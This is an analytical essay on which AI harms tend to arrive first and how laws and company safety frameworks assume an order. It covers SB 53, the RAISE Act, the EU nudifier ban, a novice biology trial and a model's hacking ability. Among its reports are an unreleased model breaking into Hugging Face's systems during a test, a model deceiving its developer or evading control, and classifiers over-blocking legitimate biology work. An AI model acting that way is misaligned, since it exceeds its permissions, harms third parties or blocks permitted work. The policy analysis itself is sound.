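# Which AI harms arrive first, and what AI rules assume about the order

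## How a rule can be read as a forecast

Governments and companies are writing rules for artificial intelligence quickly. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people), biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control. The European Union has one broad statute, the AI Act, and many developers of the most capable models publish their own safety policies.

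The people who write AI rules have limited staff, money and political attention, so they set duties and deadlines for some harms now and leave others for later. Each rule therefore rests on a sequencing assumption, which is an assumption about the order in which harms will appear. Drafters seldom state this assumption, but a reader can usually infer it from the text and then compare it with events.

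### Four families of harm

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause. In 2023, for example, users of the online forum 4chan used a voice-cloning model from the company ElevenLabs to make hateful, violent impersonations of celebrities. The case appears in Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), which draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

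An accident is harm that nobody intended. It can come from a faulty system, careless use, or an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) acting outside its instructions. In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Commentators had blamed the car's vision system.

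Concentration of power means AI moving wealth, control or political power to a few companies, states or people. In a small alleged case, critics say the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their ranking algorithms to favour their own brands over those of competing sellers on the same platforms.

Lost benefits are the good AI would have done if rules or fear had not delayed it. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT over privacy concerns, an episode that *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) examines. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software development, estimates that productivity among users in Italy immediately fell by 8.7%. This estimate is uncertain because the block covered only one tool and, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes, programmers could get round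 it at once. *Beyond Code* suggests the true loss was larger, since the average includes people who got round the block. The estimate also covers only the immediate aftermath and leaves out any effect the block had on privacy.

In 2019, when most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category, structural risk. They objected that the first two labels point at the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed. Structural risk arises when a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings so that harm follows even though nobody abuses anything and nothing breaks. Their historical example is the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one disputed reading, pushed European states towards all-or-nothing mobilisation. They counted monopoly and job loss among the structural harms,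 and they found structural causes behind the Uber crash too, since the engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues uses the same division under new names, as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Concentration of power is part of the structural category. Neither scheme includes lost benefits, because both list harms that AI causes, and lost benefits come from AI that people never got to use. The four families still overlap. Hoffmann classes the rigged rankings as intentional harm, but warns that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. When evidence is missing, Hoffmann classes a borderline case as unintended, and this default can determine which family appears to have come first.

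### Three senses of "first"

People who disagree about the order of harms often mean different things by "first". The first case is the earliest known instance of a harm, whatever its size. The first large-scale harm is the earliest one that hurts many people or does very great damage. There is no natural threshold for this, so anyone who uses the phrase has to name one. The first hard-to-reverse harm is the earliest one from which a society cannot recover its previous state without unbearable sacrifice. This last sense has to concern societies because every death is final for the victim. If single deaths counted, the Uber crash would qualify, and this sense would no longer differ from the first case. Curl and Rozenshtein give a better example, an election swung by AI-made deception, which nobody can "un-vote".

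The first harm with a clear case may not be the first to become hard to undo. Lost benefits had a clear case in 2023, when an Italian authority blocked an AI tool, but the loss was small and easy to reverse because the authority could also unblock it. Market share and political control shift gradually over years, with no particular day on which to file an incident report, so concentration may already be hard to undo by the time somebody identifies a first case.

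The distinction matters because each sense calls for different tools. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends fast containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and long monitoring with early adjustment for harms that accumulate. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before release, capability limits fixed in advance and a working shutdown method. These groups are based on speed and severity, so they don't match the three senses exactly. But they imply that a rule designed to respond to the first case of harm will be a poor defence against a harm that nobody can reverse.

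### Reading an invented rule

Suppose a legislature passes the following short act, invented here for the purpose.

> 1. Before releasing an AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, its developer shall test whether the model can help a person build a biological weapon or break into computer networks.
> 2. Starting two years after this Act takes effect, developers shall report any death or serious injury that such a model causes.
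> 3. The Agency may stop a release if it proves that the model poses an unreasonable risk.
> 4. This Act does not apply to models that a developer uses only internally, or to developers with fewer than fifty staff.

A rule's trigger is the fact that makes a duty apply. In clause 1, the trigger is computing power plus release. Drafters who choose computing power use it as a stand-in for capability, so they locate the danger in what a model could do, before anyone has used it. Hoffmann's incident data weaken the case for that choice, because harm so far correlates only weakly with capability and many cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that existing rules of this type depend on progress continuing to come from ever larger initial training runs. In clause 2, the trigger is an injury, so no duty applies until the first one occurs.

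A reader can then look at which harms the text defines. Clauses on weapons and network break-ins cover misuse, while one on "death or serious injury" will mostly cover accidents. A company could use its model to take over an entire market without triggering either kind of clause. Drafts differ a good deal in the harms they cover. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, compares a proposed Washington State bill that dealt largely with discrimination with a proposed federal act that would have required companies to look for any likely material harm to consumers. A reader can infer little about order from wording as broad as the federal act's. Even a careful list rests on the assumption that lawmakers can identify and enumerate AI's harms, which *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes as rarely questioned.

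The starting dates seem to put misuse ahead of accidents, because testing begins at once and reporting begins two years later. The dates alone are weak evidence, though, since the Agency may simply need two years to build a reporting system. Every safeguard takes time to get working after it is decided on, and a date in a statute can reflect that lead time as easily as anyone's view of when the harm will come.

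The burden of proof is more telling. Kaminski contrasts two American laws. The Delaney Clause of 1958 effectively set zero tolerance for food additives that research had linked to cancer, and made proof of safety a condition of sale. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before it could require tests or regulate. Thin evidence therefore keeps a product off the market under the 1958 approach but not under the 1976 approach, which Clause 3 follows. So although the act names only misuse and injury, its burden of proof implies that a needless delay is worse than a doubtful release, which reflects a worry about lost benefits.

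Exemptions can also be read as forecasts. Exempting models in internal use makes sense only if little goes wrong before release. The exemption for small developers could reflect a worry about lost benefits, because paperwork might keep useful products from being built, or a worry about concentration, because it might leave the market to the largest companies. The text alone doesn't show which worry motivated it.

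The whole act can then be read as roughly four predictions, any of which could turn out to be false. Misuse of a powerful, released model will cause the first large-scale harm. Accidents will come later, or at least start small enough for the Agency to learn from reports. Little harm will occur inside the companies. Unnecessary delay will do more harm than the occasional bad release.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

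Licensing, tests before release and limits on capability apply before harm occurs, while incident reports and takedown duties apply afterward. For example, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent once they are notified. Liability in court compensates victims after harm and helps prevent further harm by deterring others.

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is worth more where a harm is hard to reverse or moves too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and with a technology this general they may forbid too much. Responding afterwards lets them learn from real cases, but only after people have been harmed. Developers pay first for prevention and pass the cost on to customers, while under rules that respond to harm, victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation.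 *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports another argument for acting early, which is that people may be unable to measure an AI harm, or may not notice it at all and so never sue.

Rules that apply before harm occurs also have weaknesses. Kaminski points out that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt the technology, then tries to fix it. It deals poorly with harms that are hard to measure, and it seldom compensates anyone.

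A rule meant to prevent harm may be checked only after someone reports harm. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) separate the stage that a rule targets from the stage at which somebody checks compliance. For example, a regulator might forbid lenders to train a credit model on certain data, which targets the stage before training, but inspect the data only after borrowers complain. They favour rules aimed at the stage between training and use, because a regulator can test a trained model, unlike a loan officer's judgement, before it makes any decisions.

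### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described how people can easily change a technology early in its life but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) retells his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the car's design was still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

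Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless. He advised making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, in which he also urged keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic.

Croy's criticism of the remedy applies directly to AI rules. Flexibility costs money, and how much of it to buy depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. This argument looks hard to escape. If it is right, a policy of staying flexible and fixing things later still requires forecasting. It also assumes an order of events in which the early mistakes are visible and do little harm.

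*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that decades of experience refute the starkest version of the dilemma, partly because new technologies often carry old kinds of risk, as when a new engine emits familiar gases. It also argues that control takes technical skill, legal authority and political support, all of which vary from case to case. The hardest cases it lists include risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. AI as a whole fits the second description fairly well. Within AI, though, a car crash is a familiar kind of event for which regulators already have methods, while concentration of power depends almost entirely on how firms, voters and states react. Early rules about crashes should therefore need less guesswork than early rules about power.

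### Politics, powers and feasibility

One objection to reading rules as forecasts is that politics, courts and legal powers also shape them. Kaminski herself traces any given form of risk regulation to particular political moments, institutions and parties in power. Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds, so a state without such a law may fear a lawsuit more than it doubts the harm. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and then delayed its provisions until at least June 2026, but the delay doesn't show that lawmakers there expected discrimination to arrive later than they had first thought. Italy's data protection authority acted on privacy because that is what it has the power to enforce.

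All of this is true, so nobody can infer lawmakers' beliefs from a statute. But the sequencing assumption concerns which harms a rule prepares for. When a harm arrives, it matters which tests developers have already run, which reports an agency holds and which official can order a stop. The rule's text largely determines those things, whether lawmakers were forecasting, bargaining or copying a neighbour's bill. Kaminski similarly argues that policymakers who choose risk regulation take a stance on AI "knowingly or not". A mismatch with the likely order of harms doesn't prove a rule foolish, since it can be sensible to prepare first for a harm expected later if the safeguard takes years to build.

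The method goes wrong when a reader applies it to one law in isolation, because rules for the most advanced models usually add to older, narrower ones. California's SB 53 targets catastrophic risks and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state has separate anti-discrimination regulations for automated employment systems, so anyone who read SB 53 alone might wrongly conclude that California had put off dealing with biased hiring software.

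## The view that misuse comes first

People who expect misuse to arrive before other AI harms argue that misuse needs a capable tool and a person willing to do harm with it, and there have always been such people. Fraud, blackmail, sexual abuse and sabotage are all older than computers. Since the motive already exists, AI only has to make these crimes easier, or let people without the skill commit them.

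Other harms depend on something else happening first. A serious accident usually requires an organisation to give an AI system an important job, such as driving a car or sorting emergency patients, and organisations tend to do that cautiously. Concentration of power takes longer still. Offenders can also use less reliable technology than legitimate users can. A hospital can't rely on a diagnostic tool that is wrong one time in ten, but a fraudster who sends a million messages can make a living if one in ten thousand works.

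The argument is weaker where skill isn't what holds offenders back. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory) that individuals, criminal gangs and states all carry out cyberattacks, while attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are very rare. Someone who wants such a weapon also has to get the materials, manufacture it and distribute it, all without being detected. Barak thinks information matters most for biological weapons, because many people could already obtain the equipment.

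"Misuse comes first" can mean two different things. One version concerns rare misuse with mass casualties, in which somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon or mount a very large cyberattack. The other concerns everyday misuse such as fraud, fake sexual images and fake recordings, which hurts one person or a few at a time but happens very often. Everyday misuse began years ago, so the open question is how widespread it will become. The mass-casualty version is a forecast that misuse will cause the first large-scale harm, and perhaps the first that is hard to reverse, since nobody can recall a released pathogen. A person can hold either view without the other, and companies and lawmakers have written separate rules for each.

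### How a frontier safety framework works

Rules built on the mass-casualty version mostly began as frontier safety frameworks, which are policies AI developers publish that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities in their models. Anthropic released its first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and all three now use much the same procedure.

Company staff begin with a way someone could cause harm. They might imagine a science graduate trying to make a known pathogen, and work out which step would stop that person today. They then set a capability threshold, which is how much help a model would have to give for the person to get past that step. Testers measure each new model against the threshold. They may ask it about laboratory protocols, have it break into a practice computer network or, more rarely because it is expensive, watch people attempt a task with and without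 its help. If the model reaches the threshold, or the testers can't rule out that it has, the company has to put safeguards in place before going further.

Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes four layers that the company was planning in October 2024. It would give different kinds of users different access, use classifiers (smaller AI models) to scan each question and answer for dangerous content in real time, run slower monitoring afterward, and respond rapidly to new jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who had them could run the model without any filters.

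Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use an existing type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace a leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. There are perhaps only hundreds of such specialists in the world. The new weapons Anthropic has in mind could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. At the lower threshold, the company promises classifiers, access controls, bounties for reporting jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. At the higher one, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. Two more thresholds concern AI systems that might sabotage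 the organisations relying on them and AI that automates research, so the policy also covers accidents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards working before it deploys one. A Critical model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology, which a model meets if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good choice, because without it each new model could pass for harmless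 by being only a little better than the last.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The misuse levels cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company runs early-warning tests to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches a level.

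The three frameworks differ on which harms they include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through its product rules, while Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a frontier risk. Both companies have a threshold for hacking, but Anthropic's table doesn't, an omission that became awkward in 2026. None of the three covers ordinary fraud or fake sexual images, which the companies leave to their usage policies. The frameworks therefore address mass-casualty misuse but very little everyday misuse.

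The frameworks are also voluntary, and companies change them. Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce its own risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it rewrote its framework to separate its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following on its own (Anthropic, 2026). The company reasons that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but the strictest safeguards in the document now depend on cooperation among rivals, and most of that cooperation doesn't exist yet.

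OpenAI is changing its framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes two developments behind safety changes the company announced in August. OpenAI had concluded that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened during a test and involved no malicious user, so it was an accident under the definitions used here, although the framework's cybersecurity threshold is mainly about attackers.

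Safeguards can fail through simple neglect. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic admitted that for eleven months its bioweapon classifiers had not covered its exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, brought the admission to wider notice. Elsewhere, the same classifiers were blocking too much. That month Anthropic cut biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% because so many were false alarms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It still bars work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. Each false alarm loses a small benefit, so a company that prepares for misuse first gives up some useful science.

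### What California and New York require

Two American states have turned parts of these frameworks into law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that moved the definitions close to California's.

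| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Damage that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same |
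| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 covers a risk of damage on this scale only if the model contributes to it in one of three ways. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, commit a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. Only the weapons clause is plainly about misuse. The cyberattack clause covers a model that hacks on its own, so it arguably excludes a criminal who directs a model through each step of an attack, even though that may be the more likely crime.

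The words "single incident" matter just as much, because they exclude everyday misuse from the statute, however much of it there is. If ten thousand fraudsters each used AI to steal $100,000, they would take $1 billion in total, but no one incident would come near the threshold.

The reporting duty in SB 53 mostly begins after somebody is hurt. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. An exception covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, which the company must report even if nobody has been harmed. The 15-day deadline suits a legislature that wants to learn from events, but it would be little use during a fast-moving cyberattack, when the state would have to rely on the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

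The state laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm than the companies do. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's definition covers existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company says it deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document. An attack that killed sixty people would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but would not meet either company's definition.

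Both state laws use computing power as the trigger. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this is a mistake, and would rather judge risk by how much autonomy a system has, which tools it can use and where people use it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its tactics as it spreads between devices. Developers can't observe what happens to a model once people run it on their own machines, so a reporting duty on developers will miss those incidents. Matias and Zhang also warn that the New York law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. If misuse does come first, it could well come through a cheap model that neither law covers.

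### Novices in a biology laboratory

The biological forecast depends on the testable claim that AI can give an untrained person skills that used to take years to acquire. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes, and measuring RNA.

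The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 people could use the internet with AI blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and both had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

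Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. No single task showed a statistically significant difference in the full sample. Cell culture came closest to a significant difference, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

In the AI group's transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. This may explain why they helped so unevenly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn laboratory technique better by watching it than by reading about it.

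The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. They calculate that at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. This evidence fits modest help from AI better than no help or transformative help.

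The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But it may understate the danger in other ways. Hong and colleagues say their result is not an estimate of the worst case, because newer models make fewer errors and a determined person might learn to use them better than volunteers with four hours of training.

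The trial's participants were close to the people described in Anthropic's lower threshold. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five came from science and technology subjects. One of the models they used was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had switched on its stronger protections for that model in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the threshold applied. It did so before there was good evidence that they were needed, and the best evidence since then suggests that they came earlier than needed for novices.

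Acting before there was proof was not necessarily a mistake. About seven months passed between Anthropic's published plan for these safeguards and their first use, and a company that waited for proof would have spent those months without them. In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak expects openly available models to catch up, so he treats refusals to answer as a way to gain time for better defences, such as early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. If nobody builds those defences, the refusals will only have delayed the problem.

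The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have skills. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. The account is Anthropic's own, and use that could support weapons development falls short of making a weapon. But trained people who need help with one hard step are a more plausible threat than beginners who need help with every step, and nobody has run a public trial of this size on trained people.

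### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Hacking has no such physical bottleneck, so it is more likely to be the first large-scale misuse. The clearest test came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

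Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix their flaws before attackers had a similar tool. IAPS, a policy institute that wanted urgent government action, calls this differential access in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. It is a sequencing decision because it tries to control who gets a capability first. Anthropic made that decision even though its own framework has no threshold for hacking.

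*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on whether the danger was real or exaggerated. A cyberattack requires finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests that mostly measure exploit writing. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equal, but they were using scores from an earlier version of Mythos.

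The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and that much extra searching would itself turn up more flaws. The team that maintains curl, a much-audited piece of software that moves data across the internet, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos, and its lead developer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos improved more at ranking flaws by severity and avoiding false alarms than at finding flaws.

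Even so, the false alarms were a burden on the companies doing the repairs. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, saw a false-alarm rate of about 30% across its products with Mythos and two other models, though the rate fell as the models learned its systems. Because defenders have to check every alarm and an attacker needs only one to be real, there is reason to expect attackers to gain first from any given model.

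Barak expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. He argues that once AI makes code cheap, companies will no longer have to choose between new features and security, and a hospital that can't afford a security team could have AI agents installing its patches all night. He accepts that attackers may adopt the tools faster, so he thinks the danger is greatest early on, which is the period a head start for defenders is meant to cover.

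How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly others catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting one company's model no longer achieved much because models whose weights anyone can download were closing the gap. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks.

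It is hard to tell whether the forecast behind the Mythos restriction was right, because a restriction that works prevents the attacks that would have justified it. GPT-5.5 offers a partial comparison. Its launch caused no cyber catastrophe, as sceptics pointed out, but it was also worse than Mythos at writing exploits. A stronger model, Astra, soon followed. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance at each step. The capability assumed in the misuse forecast now exists. Whether it leads to a large attack depends on who can get access to it and how fast everyone else installs patches.

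### Rules for everyday misuse

Lawmakers who worry about everyday misuse have had real victims to consider from the start. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user of that name who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Most rules came much later, when the tools were cheap enough for schoolchildren to use.

China was early to regulate "deep synthesis", its official term for AI-made or AI-altered media. Its provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, about six weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. They require services to label content that could mislead the public, and to tell users that they need a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice. Further measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require two labels on AI-generated content, one that the audience can see or hear and one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata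 and mark uploads as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. Nobody may remove or forge a label.

A labelling duty applies to harmless and harmful content alike, so drafters don't have to predict which uses will turn out badly. But a label only helps viewers who might be fooled. A woman in a fake nude picture gains little from a caption saying it is fake. Fraudsters will also pick tools that don't add a label.

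The American approach focuses on the victim. In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of her into nude ones and shared them. Her case helped persuade Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, or to threaten to do so. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. Because the Act covers only publication and threats of it, it does not regulate the apps that make the images. The victim must also find the image before a platform has to remove it.

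The European Union targeted "nudifiers" themselves, which Euronews (2026) describes as apps that manipulate ordinary photographs to undress the people in them. The push for a ban followed an outcry in January 2026, when users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament demanded a prohibition under the AI Act. X announced changes, but these reportedly didn't apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant.

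The European Commission also opened an investigation of X that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, that law can cover a tool that a platform has built into its own service, as X had with Grok, but not a separate app that does the same thing. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the ban through Parliament, spoke of a "lacuna in the law". Negotiators had a provisional deal by early May, and Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

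The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists three prohibitions. Companies may not sell an AI system whose purpose is to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They may not sell any other AI system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent this. Nobody may use an AI system to make such material. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), and offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

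The part about reasonable measures will probably matter most, because it applies to general image generators whose makers never intended them for this. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of what providers might need, though much will depend on how strictly regulators read the requirement. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Addition to the AI Act*, support the ban but warn that careless drafting could catch legitimate uses. They also argue that the harm extends beyond the individual victims, who are overwhelmingly women, because fear of becoming one silences people and keeps them out of public life.

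The ban came about eleven months after the Grok outcry, which is quick for European legislation. That speed shows how much easier it is to write a rule for a harm everybody has just seen than for one only testers have measured. The Chinese, American and European rules all followed cases of the harm they address. It is fair to say that the everyday version of this view has already been right about the first case. Whether it is also right about the first large-scale harm depends on the numbers in the incident records.

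The package that banned nudifiers also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of products. These duties will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for those built into products. Parliament's stated reason was that the necessary standards and support weren't ready yet. A European regulator can already fine the maker of a nudifier, but it must wait another year to enforce the new duties on software that screens job applicants.

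## The view that accidents and faulty products come first

Officials who regulate toys, lifts or medical devices usually start by asking what a product does in ordinary use and how its maker would find out if it went wrong, rather than who might want to hurt somebody. People who look at AI this way expect accidents to come first. Software already sorts job applications, scores borrowers and marks exams, and some of it misjudges people even when nobody is misusing it.

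Those who expect misuse to come first reply that organisations are cautious about giving AI important jobs. That is true when the organisation pays for the mistakes, as a hospital does when a bad diagnostic tool gets it sued. Organisations have the least reason for caution when the mistakes harm strangers. For example, an employer whose CV-sorting software rejects a good applicant hires someone else and may never learn of the mistake.

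Small errors also add up in these uses. Suppose employers run two million qualified applicants a year through one tool, and it wrongly rejects one in fifty. It would then reject 40,000 qualified people a year, none of whom can see how it treated anybody else. According to the European Commission's overview of the EU AI Act, one reason for the law is that often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether it treated an applicant for a job or a public benefit unfairly.

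This case is hard to check because if victims can't see the failures, nobody can count them. The belief that systems fail daily therefore rests more on how people use the software than on recorded cases. A regulator who holds that belief will want makers to look for faults before a sale and report faults after it, which is roughly what the AI Act requires.

### The list of 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (April 2021), the original proposal for the AI Act, lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III. They fall in areas including hiring, education, credit, migration and policing. The Commission wrote that it had limited the list to systems whose risks had "already materialised" or probably would soon. The list is therefore a short-term forecast about first cases and everyday harm.

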